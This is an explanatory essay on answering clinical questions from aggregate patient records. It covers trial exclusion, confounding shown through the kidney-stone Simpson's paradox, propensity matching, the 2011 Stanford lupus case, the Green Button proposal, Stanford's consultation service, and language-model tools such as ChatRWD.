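# Real-world evidence at the point of care: using aggregate patient records to answer clinical questions, and the risks

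## Why a doctor would consult other patients' records, and why the answer can mislead

Real-world evidence at the point of care means analysing the records of earlier, similar patients to answer a question about one patient during that patient's treatment. *Real-world data* are the information that hospitals, clinics and insurers store in the course of routine care and billing. *Real-world evidence* is a conclusion about a treatment or an outcome that an analyst draws from those data. The *point of care* is when and where a clinician has to decide.

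The idea of consulting other patients' records is older than the electronic record. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) traces the first efforts to the 1970s. The modern form comes from Stanford, where doctors reported in 2011 that they had searched their hospital's records to decide how to treat a girl with lupus. Since 2024, companies have added language models, which either search the published literature or run the study of patient records themselves.

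### What trials leave out

The strongest evidence about a treatment usually comes from a *randomised trial*, a study that assigns treatments by chance. The assignment doesn't depend on how ill a patient is, so the groups differ only by luck and by treatment. If their outcomes differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the cause.

Trials also have strict rules about who may enter. He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, gathered 50 studies that had applied the entry rules of published trials to ordinary patients with the disease. Across 305 trials, the median trial would have excluded 77.1% of these patients. The median was 34.9% for atrial fibrillation, 83.0% for high blood pressure and 96.0% for asthma. These figures are rough. Most of the studies could check only some of a trial's rules, which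 makes the estimates too low, but the comparisons that He and colleagues judged least open to bias gave a lower average of 59.9%, which is still most patients.

The patients trials exclude are often the ones doctors are least sure about. Of the neuropathic pain trials in *Exclusion criteria in clinical trials of treatments for neuropathic pain*, 86.4% excluded people with other medical conditions. In *Most of moderate to severe ulcerative colitis patients in academic clinical practice*, Elmasry, Pasha and colleagues (2026) checked 150 patients at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona against seven recent trials of drugs for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. Only 42.7% would have qualified for at least one trial. The most common reason the others did not qualify was a drug they were taking or had recently taken. A referral centre sees harder cases than most clinics do, so the share of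 patients who qualify may be higher elsewhere.

A patient who fails the entry rules of one trial may still be covered by evidence from another. *Eligibility of real-world patients for aspirin primary prevention trials in cardiovascular disease* (Holder, Morales and colleagues, 2026) applied the rules of 14 trials of aspirin for preventing a first heart attack or stroke to 570,211 people in England aged 40 or over without known cardiovascular disease. The median trial would have excluded 90.7% of them, but only 24.0% failed the rules of all 14. A trial's result may also hold for people it excluded, since a drug that works at 60 may well work at 75. But exclusion probably does matter for aspirin, because the trials often left out people at high risk of bleeding, the drug's main harm. Holder and colleagues conclude that many of the trials may overstate aspirin's net benefit.

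Many treatment comparisons have never been made, and no programme of trials will cover them all. Twenty common chronic conditions can combine into 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, even before counting the drugs available for each.

### The claim that under 20% of decisions rest on good evidence

Advocates of record studies often sum up the gap in evidence with a single number. In the introduction to *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) write that "in some specialties" quality evidence supports less than 20% of daily medical decisions. In their conclusion they drop the qualifier and write that nearly 80% of care decisions lack high-quality evidence because no specific study exists. For both claims they cite "Deciding without data", which Darst and colleagues published in *Congenital Heart Disease* in 2010. That study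 covered one small specialty, the care of children with heart disease, and classified decisions by the reasons the cardiologists themselves gave.

*Deciding Without Data* (Nathan, Uzosike and colleagues, 2020) later used the same method in children's orthopaedics. It recorded 1,150 decisions by eight surgeons in an outpatient clinic, who picked their reasons from a list of 12. The surgeons attributed 17.8% of the decisions to scientific studies, and 7.3% to a study specific to the decision. They chose "first principles" (27.0%) and experience (22.0%) more often. The 17.8% combines different kinds of decisions, however. The surgeons attributed 34.6% of decisions about operating to studies, but 10.4% of decisions about when to see the patient again, which were the most frequent kind.

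So the denominator includes much that nobody would ever run a trial on. The numerator may also include decisions that trials support, because a surgeon may cite experience as the reason for them. The two studies measured what doctors in two children's specialties had in mind, not the share of treatment decisions for which no study exists. Low and colleagues made that inference themselves, and many of them worked for Atropos Health, which sells studies of patient records on request. The exclusion rates are better evidence of a gap, though they do not yield a single percentage for all of medicine.

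### What the records hold and how to question them

An *electronic health record (EHR)* is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient, with diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and notes. An EHR database pools many such files, often without the notes. Low and colleagues used one that covered 63 million patients in the United States, with coded data on drugs, laboratory results, procedures and diagnoses. Such a database typically misses care given at an unconnected hospital. English records have fewer such gaps because specialists write to the patient's general practitioner, and Holder and colleagues could also link the practitioners' files to hospital admissions and deaths. Even so, they could not select patients by comparing blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, as two aspirin trials had done, because doctors rarely record that comparison.

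An insurance-claims database is a collection of bills, each with a date, a charge, and codes for the diagnosis, the procedure or the drug dispensed. Unlike a single hospital's EHR, it covers a patient's care at every hospital that bills the same insurer. It usually lacks test results, blood pressure, notes and anything the patient paid for in cash, and the records end when the patient changes insurer. These omissions are serious because the heart-failure doctors surveyed in *Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools* consistently relied on vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes.

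An analyst querying either kind of database first breaks the question into four parts (*PICO*): population, intervention, comparator and outcome. *PICOT* adds the time frame. One of Low and colleagues' test questions includes all five parts. Among men over 50 with Crohn's disease (population), do those on ustekinumab (intervention) and those on infliximab (comparator) differ in hospital admissions (outcome) over one year (time)?

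A database has no entry for "patients like mine", so each part of the question needs a *phenotype*, the set of codes, drugs, test values or words that finds the right patients in the records. In an example from Gombar and colleagues, a doctor asked whether people with a mildly raised result on a light-chain test, which measures fragments of antibodies in the blood, go on to develop cancer. The phenotype for these patients was adults with no earlier blood cancer, a first kappa result from 2.1 to 5.0 or a first lambda result from 2.7 to 5.0, and a normal ratio between the two. A list of diagnosis codes defined the cancers. Mistakes at this step are easy to make and hard to see afterwards. In one of the studies that Low and colleagues checked, the phenotype for leg surgery included arm operations.

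A *cohort* is the group of patients a phenotype selects, followed over time. Comparing the outcomes of two cohorts is an *observational study*, because doctors or patients chose the treatments and the analyst only looks at what happened. The result is often given as a *relative risk*, which is the rate of the outcome in one group divided by the rate in the other. If 10 of 100 patients die on one drug and 20 of 100 die on another, the relative risk of death on the first drug compared with the second is 0.5. The term is used even when the outcome is a good one.

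### Kidney stones, counted two ways

In an observational study the groups may differ from the start. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as a success if after three months the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Percutaneous surgery, a keyhole operation through a small cut in the skin, succeeded in 289 of 350. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, set out the same patients by the size of their stones:

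| Stones | Open surgery | Percutaneous surgery | Relative risk of success, open against percutaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 1.07 |
| 2 cm or more, or several stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 1.06 |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 0.94 |

Percutaneous surgery has the better rate overall and the worse rate in both groups that make up the total. There is no slip in the table. An overall rate is an average of the rates for small and large stones, weighted by how many patients had each:

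- Open surgery: (87 × 93.1% + 263 × 73.0%) ÷ 350 = 78.0%
- Percutaneous surgery: (270 × 86.7% + 80 × 68.8%) ÷ 350 = 82.6%

Large stones are harder to clear with either operation. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the patients who had percutaneous (keyhole) surgery. The keyhole operation looked better because surgeons used it mostly on easier cases.

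This is *confounding*, a false or distorted treatment effect caused by the treated groups already differing in something that affects the outcome. Stone size is the confounder, since it influenced both the choice of operation and the chance of success. When confounding is strong enough to reverse a result, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox.

One way to correct the comparison is to estimate how each operation would have done with the same mix of patients. Of all 700, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With that mix, open surgery would have succeeded in 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3% of cases, and percutaneous surgery in 77.9%. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same correction and also puts open surgery ahead. The lead of about 5 points is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from 1 point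 in favour of percutaneous surgery to 12 in favour of open surgery. So although the example shows clearly how a comparison can flip, it is weak evidence about which operation was better.

Stone size may not be the only factor that distorts the comparison. Léon Bottou, in *Confounding* (2018), points out that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its success. Accounting for that might reverse the result again, but the table doesn't include the data needed to check. If a coin toss had decided the operation, neither the surgeon's experience nor the size of the stone could have influenced the choice.

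Suppose a urologist asks a records system what happened to "patients like mine", and the phenotype is a diagnosis code for kidney stones. The code does not give the stone's diameter, which may appear in the text of a scan report in an EHR but will generally be missing from a claims database. The system would return the bottom row of the table, 78.0% against 82.6%, and the urologist would have no reason to doubt it. A narrower phenotype makes the patients more alike but leaves fewer of them. Even in this study, only 80 people had percutaneous surgery for large stones.

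### What matching can and cannot repair

The usual remedy in record studies is *propensity-score matching*. A propensity score is a patient's estimated chance of receiving one treatment rather than the other, based on their record before treatment. The analyst calculates it with a statistical model that predicts the treatment from factors such as age, sex, and earlier diagnoses and drugs. The analyst then pairs patients who had one treatment with patients who had the other but had similar scores, excludes anyone without a match, and compares outcomes among the rest.

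With stone size as the only recorded feature, the kidney-stone patients have two scores. Surgeons chose open surgery for 87 of the 357 patients with small stones, a chance of 24%, and for 263 of the 343 with large stones, a chance of 77%. Matching would give 87 pairs with small stones and 80 pairs with large ones. On average, the success rates would be 83.5% for open surgery and 78.1% for percutaneous surgery. Matching therefore removes percutaneous surgery's misleading lead, but it discards 366 of the 700 patients.

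A real score may condense hundreds of features into one number, which is useful because hardly any patient exactly matches another on even 20 of them. Two matched patients can therefore look quite different, but the method tries to balance the groups as a whole.

But if the records don't include stone size, all 700 patients look identical, every score is 50%, and the analyst pairs people at random. The result goes back to 78.0% against 82.6%, now labelled "after matching". Increasing the number of patients from 700 to 7 million would only narrow the margin of error around the same wrong answer.

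Real cases are often less stark, because recorded features can partly stand in for a missing one. Frail patients, for instance, tend to have more admissions, so matching on admissions would remove some of the bias from frailty, but no one can tell from the records alone how much remains. Gombar and colleagues compared 760 patients whose light chains were mildly raised with 1,012 whose results were normal, and found that more of the first group later developed blood cancers. The finding survived matching, which, with this limit in mind, they describe as a control for confounding by "observable patient characteristics".

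### Two ways to use a language model

*Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* is a method in which a language model first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, uses it to summarise published research. This helps a doctor who has no time to read twenty papers, but it helps much less when trials excluded similar patients or nobody has studied the patient's combination of illnesses, because the model can only summarise what has been published.

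Atropos Health's ChatRWD is an *agentic system*, a language model that plans steps and uses tools, such as a database or a statistics program, to finish a task. It restates the doctor's question as a PICO, looks up phenotypes in a library, generates the code that selects the cohorts, and passes them to a separate program for the statistics. The model then summarises the result. The doctor can correct the PICO and the phenotypes before the study runs. Low and colleagues tried ChatRWD and OpenEvidence on 50 questions and consider them complementary, with ChatRWD more useful where no published study exists. In those cases, ChatRWD produces a new observational study, which is as open to confounding as the kidney-stone table. OpenEvidence has the same problem whenever the papers it retrieves are observational.

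## The 2011 lupus case and the Green Button proposal

In early 2010, a Stanford doctor treated a 13-year-old girl who had arrived by helicopter at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital with failing kidneys. The girl had lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. In less than four hours, the doctor did by hand much of what ChatRWD now does automatically. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011), a two-page article, described the case and inspired the proposal to put a "Green Button" in every electronic record.

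### One girl and 98 earlier patients

Jennifer Frankovich, the rheumatologist on call, was worried by the girl's heavy proteinuria (large amounts of protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage), inflamed pancreas, and antiphospholipid antibodies, which make clots more likely. A clot could have killed her. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, would lower that risk but could make her bleed, and she needed a kidney biopsy, according to Stanford's news release on the case (Digitale, 2011). Doctors did not normally give anticoagulants to children with lupus, even critically ill ones.

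Frankovich found no study of such a patient. Her fellow paediatric rheumatologists disagreed about what to do. Digitale reports that the colleagues Frankovich consulted thought the drug was probably unnecessary but had little evidence for this view.

She then turned to STRIDE, a research database of the hospital's electronic records with text search. Her division had already assembled a cohort of 98 children with lupus, treated between October 2004 and July 2009, to study the disease's complications. This saved her the slowest step. Gombar and colleagues later noted that building a cohort can take several weeks. She searched the 98 records for words such as "thrombosis" and "pancreatitis", read the sentences around each match, and counted the cases. Ten of the children had developed a clot while acutely ill.

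She told Standen (2015), in *Big Data Not A Cure-All In Medicine*, that when she took the numbers back to the team, "universally everybody said, wow". The girl received an anticoagulant within 24 hours of admission. She had no clot and no lasting harm from the drug.

### Checking the arithmetic

Frankovich and colleagues printed the number of clots among the children with each risk factor, and a relative risk with its 95% confidence interval. Subtracting from the totals gives the clots among all the other children, and from those a relative risk that anyone can check:

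| Risk factor | Clots among children with it | Clots among the rest | Printed relative risk (interval) | Relative risk from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy proteinuria at any time | 8 of 36 (22%) | 2 of 62 (3%) | 7.8 (1.7–50) | 6.9 |
| Heavy proteinuria for over 60 days | 7 of 23 (30%) | 3 of 75 (4%) | 14.7 (3.3–96) | 7.6 |
| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 90 (6%) | 11.8 (3.8–27) | 11.3 |
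| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 (12%) | 4 of 47 (9%) | 1.0 (0.3–3.7) | 1.4 |

Recalculating from the article's counts gives almost the printed relative risk for pancreatitis, but only 7.6 for persistent proteinuria, about half the printed 14.7. Frankovich and colleagues don't specify their comparison groups, so any explanation for the difference is a guess. They may have compared the 23 children with persistent proteinuria only with those who never had heavy proteinuria, but 7 of 23 against 2 of 62 still gives only 9.4. A relative risk of 14.7 would require a clot rate of about 2% in the comparison group, or one child in 48. The team would probably have made the same decision at 7.6, but 14.7 is the largest relative risk in the article, and readers can't reproduce it from the counts printed beside it.

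The numbers are so small that the intervals are very wide, and the data are consistent with anything from a threefold to a 96-fold risk with persistent proteinuria. If the search had missed two clots among the other 75 children, the recomputed 7.6 would fall to 4.6. But chance alone is a poor explanation for the pancreatitis result. If pancreatitis were unrelated to clotting, a random draw of eight of the 98 children would include five or more of the ten with clots only about once in 5,500 draws.

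That calculation assumes that the question came before the data, which may not be true here. Frankovich and colleagues wrote that they lacked even "a single anecdote" to go on. But Veronique Greenwood, in a New York Times article that Predictive Analytics World republished, reports that Frankovich remembered earlier lupus patients with the same symptoms who had developed clots. "I could not forget these cases," she said. If she had seen those children at Packard during the study years, they are among the ten in the table, and the search partly recounted the cases that had prompted it. She would still have learned how many similar children had *not* developed clots, which people tend to forget.

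### Keywords, aspirin and sixty days

Each row of the table depends on a roughly defined phenotype. The printed keywords for clots were "thrombus", "thrombosis" and "blood clot". Reading the surrounding sentences would catch a false match such as "no sign of thrombosis", but it would not find a clot that a doctor had recorded only as "DVT" (deep vein thrombosis).

To find patients with antiphospholipid antibodies, Frankovich searched for the keyword "aspirin", because the hospital gave the drug to every patient with these antibodies. She then confirmed the antibodies in the likely patients' laboratory results. This shortcut was sensible, but it made the row nearly impossible to interpret, because aspirin itself reduces clotting. The row compared children who had the antibodies and took aspirin with children who mostly had neither. A relative risk of 1.0 could mean that the antibodies were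 harmless in these children or that the aspirin was working. The antibodies were among the doctors' reasons for worry, and the search could not show whether that worry was justified.

The largest relative risk is for children whose heavy proteinuria lasted more than 60 days. The girl's doctors had only just diagnosed her lupus, so unless someone had tested her urine months earlier, they could not know on her first day whether her proteinuria would last that long. The row that applied to her at that point was proteinuria "at any time", where 22% of children had clots. The table also doesn't break down the results by combinations of factors. At most eight of the 98 children had both her kidney trouble and her pancreatitis, and possibly none had all three of her complications.

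### The search measured the risk, and the doctors had to decide on a drug

In PICO terms, the search had a population and an outcome but no intervention. It estimated how often children like this one develop clots, but even a perfect count would not have shown how many of those clots an anticoagulant would prevent or how many children would bleed because of it.

The benefit of an anticoagulant depends on the child's risk of a clot. If the drug halves that risk, treating 100 children would prevent 15 clots when the risk is 30%, but only two when it is 4%. To weigh that benefit against the harm, the doctors also needed to know how many serious bleeds to expect, and that number might be high for children about to have a biopsy. They probably couldn't have learned it from the 98 records, because so few of the children would have received an anticoagulant.

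The girl stayed free of clots, but *Big Data and Clinical Trials in Medicine*, a comment on the case, points out that this does nothing to confirm the association. If her risk without treatment was 30%, she had a 70% chance of avoiding a clot anyway. Even at the 63% risk in the pancreatitis row, more than one such child in three would avoid one. Frankovich and colleagues conceded as much, writing that "we may never really know" whether they had decided correctly. They defended the decision by saying they had used the best data available. That is a fair defence of the doctors, but it leaves open how good the data were.

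The hospital did not adopt the method. Greenwood reports that after the article appeared, the hospital warned Frankovich not to run such analyses again until it had a proper framework for using patients' information. By January 2015 she was telling Standen, "We're actually not doing this anymore." Standen gives reasons that concern error more than privacy: the doctor might choose the wrong search terms, the search engine might have bugs, or someone might have transcribed the records wrongly. Frankovich agreed that the method was too risky without a better system.

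### Forerunners from the 1970s

Digitale's release presented the case as the first time doctors had used aggregate electronic records to make a hard decision, in real time, about a patient with a rare disease. The claim needs all of those qualifiers, because Rubinstein's 1970 Yale medical thesis, *Estimating Prognosis with the Aid of a Conversational-Mode Computer Program*, had already described a program that held the histories of 678 lung cancer patients. A doctor typed a new patient's features into a terminal and got back the outcomes of a "resemblance group" of earlier patients. Rubinstein reasoned that one doctor sees too few patients, remembers them unreliably and can't put numbers on the result. The Stanford team gave very similar reasons forty years later.

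In *A new information system for medical practice*, Rosati, McNeer and colleagues (1975) at Duke University described a data bank of more than 3,000 patients with known or suspected heart disease. It gave doctors a printed prognosis for each new patient. Stanford's own forerunner was ARAMIS, a network of data banks on arthritis and related diseases, including lupus. Bruce and Fries (2005), in a history of the network, recall that the early data had many gaps and that too many patients dropped out. The researchers responded by adding a research protocol to routine care, with regular questionnaires and staff who traced missing patients. A search of ordinary hospital records relies on data collected without such a protocol.

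The Duke group also wanted to compare treatments. McNeer, Starmer and colleagues (1974), in *The Nature of Treatment Selection in Coronary Artery Disease*, argued that such comparisons were valid because doctors' choices in chronic disease are close to random with respect to long-term outcomes. Two-year survival was about the same for the 402 heart patients they studied who were treated with drugs and the 379 who had bypass surgery. Surgery looked better in one of 12 subgroups, with 90% of surgical patients alive compared with 76% of those treated with drugs. Patients in this subgroup had three narrowed arteries, an abnormally contracting heart and a normal result on a test of oxygen in the blood.

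Six years later some of the same researchers tested how reliable such a finding is. In *Clinical Judgment and Statistics*, Lee, McNeer and colleagues (1980) took 1,073 heart patients from the data bank, all treated with drugs, and split them at random into two groups with imaginary "treatments". Because the groups were not actually treated differently, their overall survival should have been similar, and it was. But among the 397 patients with three narrowed arteries and an abnormally contracting heart, much the same kind of patient as in 1974, one group lived significantly longer. Adjusting for small differences between the groups could explain that gap. When Lee and colleagues narrowed the subgroup to the 298 patients with no history of heart failure, three-year survival was 60% in one group and 80% in the other, and adjustment did not remove the difference.

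Lee and colleagues give the general formula for the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good. If an analyst makes *k* independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, that chance is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40% for ten comparisons and 64% for twenty.

### What the Green Button would do

After the lupus case, Christopher Longhurst, who co-wrote the report on it, wondered how doctors could do the same thing routinely. In *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data*, Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014) proposed a function in the EHR that would show a clinician what had happened to similar patients. They presented it as a way to settle a dispute between some health system leaders, who wanted large studies of existing records to replace traditional trials, and some trial researchers, who wanted to use the same records to run trials more cheaply.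 Longhurst and colleagues thought medicine needed both. The button would help with decisions for which no trial existed, and the questions it could not answer would show where randomised trials were needed.

Stanford Medicine's *On the button* illustrates the idea with an invented patient, Vera, who is 55, of Vietnamese descent, and has asthma and newly discovered high blood pressure. Her doctor only has to press the button. "You don't have to type anything in," said Nigam Shah, the informatics researcher among the proposal's three authors. Within minutes the system searches millions of records and summarises how 25, 100 or perhaps 1,000 very similar patients fared on various blood-pressure drugs. In Vera's case, one drug stands out as working particularly well.

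This question is much harder to answer from records than Frankovich's. She counted clots, but Vera's doctor wants to know which drug is best, which means comparing treatments, with the same confounding as in the kidney-stone table. Doctors tend to avoid giving beta-blockers, a common type of blood-pressure drug, to people with asthma because the drugs can narrow the airways. The asthmatic patients who did get them would therefore mostly have mild asthma, making the drugs look safer than they are.

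The name plays on the Blue Button, which lets patients view, download and send their own medical records. The Green Button instead gives its user a summary of many patients' records, without showing any individual record.

John Halamka, a doctor and hospital information chief in Boston, used his wife's case to explain the appeal of aggregate patient records in *Real-time big data analytics for clinical care*. She was diagnosed with stage IIIA breast cancer in December 2011. Her tumour had receptors for oestrogen and progesterone but tested negative for HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target. He imagined pressing a button in her record to see the treatments, side effects, cure rates, complications and costs for all 50-year-old Asian women with similar tumours. He accepted that this would not show what caused what, but valued it as a picture of experience and standard practice.

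Halamka also warned that patient data can mislead. In one set of hospital data, the average white blood cell count was 5 at noon and 13 at 3 a.m., not because of the hour but because the people who have blood drawn at 3 a.m. are the sick ones. He then noted that patients tested at 3 a.m. tend to get a blood culture at 4 and antibiotics at 5, and suggested that the system might prompt the doctor to order all three together. This suggestion is harder to accept because it turns a record of what doctors usually do into advice about what to do next, without checking whether the antibiotics helped. He also named QPID, a company that summarised patient records, as a possible route to the Green Button. The version of his column on MassDevice discloses that he sat on QPID's advisory board.

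### The obstacles its authors saw

Shah's first worry was, "What if you press the Green Button and nothing happens?" The more unusual the patient, the more records are needed to find similar ones. Eight of Packard's 98 children with lupus had pancreatitis. At that rate, finding 100 children with both conditions would take the records of about 1,200 children with lupus, or a dozen hospitals like Packard. Stanford's adult hospitals and clinics had nearly 2 million patient records and the University of California's had 14 million, but the databases were not compatible. Shah said any hospital chief would throw out anyone who proposed sharing data, because a leak would be so costly. His workaround was to send the question to each hospital, which would keep its patient records and return only summary statistics.

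Longhurst and colleagues also thought that the federal privacy rule might need revision before doctors could use patient data this way. Some doctors might resent an algorithm, but Shah said that the button would only report "the outcomes of the best guesses of 100 of your colleagues", and that doctors would be free to ignore them. Stanford Medicine's account does not list confounding among the obstacles.

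Only one part of the Green Button proposal could have shown which treatment was better. Where the records could not separate two accepted treatments, the system would suggest giving one to this patient and the other to the next similar patient, and would follow what happened. A known weakness of strict alternation is that a doctor who knows which treatment is next can hold a patient back. Randomisation avoids that. Stanford Medicine describes a trial run in which researchers randomly assigned consenting patients to one of two insulin regimens and software followed them.

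Its promoters did not always distinguish between the two functions. Goldman (2015) wrote in an earlier version of the Stanford article that the button might "substitute for randomized trials" as well as generate them. The later version says only that it may support trials. Shah had a financial interest in the idea. He had co-founded Kyron, a company that raised several million dollars and licensed Stanford technology to build the button.

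### Trials, records and memory

Long before the Green Button proposal, the biostatistician David Byar argued in *Why Data Bases Should Not Replace Randomized Clinical Trials* (1980) that data banks would not generally support sound conclusions about treatments. Besides confounding, he listed missing data, too many comparisons, and definitions that differ between clinics and change over time. All of these problems apply to the Green Button, especially the number of comparisons. If doctors used it to compare 1,000 pairs of equally good treatments, about 50 of the answers would show a "significant" difference by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold, and each doctor would see only one answer.

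*EHRs and RCTs*, an essay on the website of the statistician Frank Harrell, quantifies the effect of the bias. Suppose blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and some unrecorded reason for choosing one of two drugs shifts the comparison by 2 mmHg. With *m* patients on each drug, the average squared error is 128/*m* in a randomised trial and 128/*m* + 4 in a study of records. Adding patients shrinks only the first term. A trial reaches an error of 4 with 32 patients on each drug, so 64 randomised patients give as accurate a comparison as an unlimited number of records. The result depends on the assumed bias, and if that were 1 mmHg, the trial would need 256 patients in total.

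According to the essay, good records can predict what will happen to patients under current care but should not be used to choose between treatments. Harrell had worked with the Duke data bank and co-authored a paper with Rosati, Lee and colleagues (1982) that defended observational databases as the most feasible way to see whether patients' prospects were changing over time, which is also a claim about prognosis. By this standard, it was reasonable for Frankovich to use records to count clots, if only on a small scale, but not for Vera to use them to choose a drug.

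At the other extreme, Atul Butte, who studied medical data at Stanford, told Standen that the scientific method itself was "growing obsolete" because the measurements already existed. The Green Button proposal did not go that far. Robert Harrington, the cardiologist who co-wrote it, said that doctors should of course use trial evidence when they have it. He and his co-authors replied to critics that doctors without such evidence fall back on recollection and opinion. Scott Sutherland, who was senior author on the lupus article, told Digitale that doctors' recall can be biased, and the article calls the search "more helpful and accurate" than memory and colleagues' views.

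That is plausible for a count, because ninety-eight charts are more than anyone can remember, and they include the children who did well. But the team never measured the accuracy of either, and Daniel Rubin, another Stanford informatics researcher, told Greenwood that no study had shown whether decisions made from such data help patients more often than they harm them. Frankovich's colleagues were rightly cautious about her recollection of earlier cases and did not act on it, but they changed their minds at once when she came back with a table. A wrong table might have persuaded them just as quickly, and they had no second analyst to check it.

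By 2019 Shah and Harrington, writing with Gombar, had dropped the idea of a button that works without typing. They wanted an expert to read each question and interpret each answer, and had begun offering this as a consultation service at Stanford.

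## The Stanford consultation service and its first 100 requests

Stanford ran the service as a research study from 2017 to August 2019. A doctor emailed a question, and a team of four answered it using the records of earlier patients. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team worked and the results of the first 100 requests. It also reports how often the method finds effects that aren't there, which no one checked for the lupus search.

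### From an email to a second opinion

After the email, the team's informatics clinician, a doctor trained in handling medical data, interviewed the requesting doctor and turned the question into a PICOT. Within a few months, the clinician was searching the records during the interview so the doctor could immediately loosen any definition that matched very few patients. A data specialist then built the cohorts, and a data scientist ran the statistics and helped the clinician write a report. The report gave the original question, the PICOT version, a description of the patients, the analysis and an interpretation. The team then went through it with the doctor in person.

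Gombar and colleagues defended this labour as keeping an "expert in the loop". They contrasted it with self-service tools that process the data out of the doctor's sight and leave the doctor to interpret the result. They argued that because records are incomplete and statistical methods fallible, the doctor needs someone who can judge how reliable a given answer is.

The team could search three databases:

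| Database | People | Years covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's own records | 3.1 million | 1995–2019 | Diagnoses, procedures, drugs, test results, notes |
| IBM MarketScan | 124 million | 2007–2015 | Insurance claims |
| Optum Clinformatics | 53 million | 2003–2016 | Insurance claims |

Of the 83 requests the team completed, 78 used only Stanford's records, the smallest of the databases, four used only claims data and one used both. In *The Green Button Project*, a slide talk on the pilot, Callahan (2019) estimated that claims data could have answered only 36–40% of the questions the team answered from Stanford's records. Many questions depended on a test result, which claims lack.

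### Searching by the order of events

Frankovich had searched 98 charts for keywords. The consultation team instead used the Advanced Cohort Engine (ACE), a search engine it had built for dated patient records. ACE stores each patient's whole record together in chronological order, whereas an ordinary database keeps diagnoses and drugs in separate tables and has to join them to show which came first.

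Callahan, Polony and colleagues (2021), in *ACE*, give the example of men over 65 with type 2 diabetes who had a first stroke within three months of taking glipizide, a diabetes drug. The query builds up the group in steps:

1. Find patients with two diabetes codes or two high results on a test of long-term blood sugar.
2. Drop those who had a stroke before the diabetes appeared.
3. Keep those with a glipizide prescription after the diabetes appeared.
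4. Look for a stroke in the three months after the prescription, and keep the men over 65.

ACE is fast because an index rules out most patients before the engine reads any record in full. In a similar search for older men with diabetes and a blood glucose test, the index cut 2.8 million patients to fewer than 21,000 in 38 milliseconds. The engine then draws each match as a horizontal line with the relevant events in colour, so the data specialist can check whether the search found the right people. This check is necessary because a search can define a condition too narrowly. The glipizide example uses a single diagnosis code to identify strokes, so it would miss any stroke that a hospital had filed under another code.

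### Two kinds of matching

When a doctor wanted to compare treatments, the team matched patients in two ways and reported both results. One, called "simple matching," paired patients of similar age, sex, length of record and year of entry into the cohort. The team measured similarity with the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much each feature varies and for correlations between features, and rejected pairs that were too far apart.

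The other method was propensity-score matching with a very large number of features, which were counts of the patient's earlier diagnoses, procedures and drugs in successive periods before treatment. A model with that many features can easily fit chance patterns in the data, so the team used a form of logistic regression that penalises large weights. Callahan and colleagues don't list test results among the features, so two groups could match well on the listed features while one had much worse kidney function.

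Callahan reported in a talk that the two kinds of matching agreed 79% of the time. In about a fifth of cases, the answer depended on which kind was used, a technical choice that few of the requesting doctors could have judged.

### Five days and $550

The median consultation took 5 days, and the team finished 71 of the 83 within 10 days. By the end of the study it had returned 19 reports in 48 hours or less, partly by reusing old cohort definitions. Armitage (2021), in *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments*, an article from Stanford's communications office, says that results typically came back within 72 hours, which is shorter than the paper's five-day median. Five days is fast enough for many clinic patients, but it would have been too slow for the girl with lupus, who received her anticoagulant within 24 hours of admission.

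Callahan and colleagues estimated the cost at about $550 per consultation. They assumed a team of one full-time informatics doctor, two full-time data specialists and a data scientist working one day a week. Salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area would come to $505,000 a year, and data and computing to $70,000. If the team answered 20 questions a week, or 1,040 a year, each would cost $553 ($575,000 ÷ 1,040).

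That price assumes enough requests to keep the team fully occupied. The pilot handled about 150 consultations in roughly two years, and at that rate of 75 a year, the same full-time team would cost about $7,700 per consultation. Gombar and colleagues did not know whether insurers would pay even the lower price.

### What doctors asked and what they did with the answers

The first 100 requests came from 53 clinicians, most often in internal medicine, and 24 of these clinicians asked more than once. The team could not complete 17 requests because the records lacked the necessary data, too few patients qualified, nobody could define the cohort, or the question needed a type of study the service did not offer.

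Of the 83 requests the service completed, more than half (48) were descriptive analyses, such as a count or the rate of some event, and did not assess which treatment was better. The other 35 compared treatments.

Ten consultations changed patient care, 52 guided further research and 17 contributed directly to work such as a conference abstract or a grant application. A consultation could count in more than one of these categories, and 27 had no clear outcome. "Changed patient care" was defined generously, to mean that the doctor said in the debrief that they would treat a current or future patient differently.

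Four of the ten were among the 29 requests about how Stanford managed some group of patients, three were among the 11 about laboratory tests, one was among the four about prognosis, and two were the only requests about rare diseases. None of the 34 requests about how particular drugs or other treatments performed changed anyone's care, although Vera's doctor, in the Green Button example, had that sort of question. Perhaps the doctors who made these requests mostly had research in mind from the start. Or perhaps, as Callahan and colleagues suggest about the consultations that led to no action, some of the findings weren't convincing enough.

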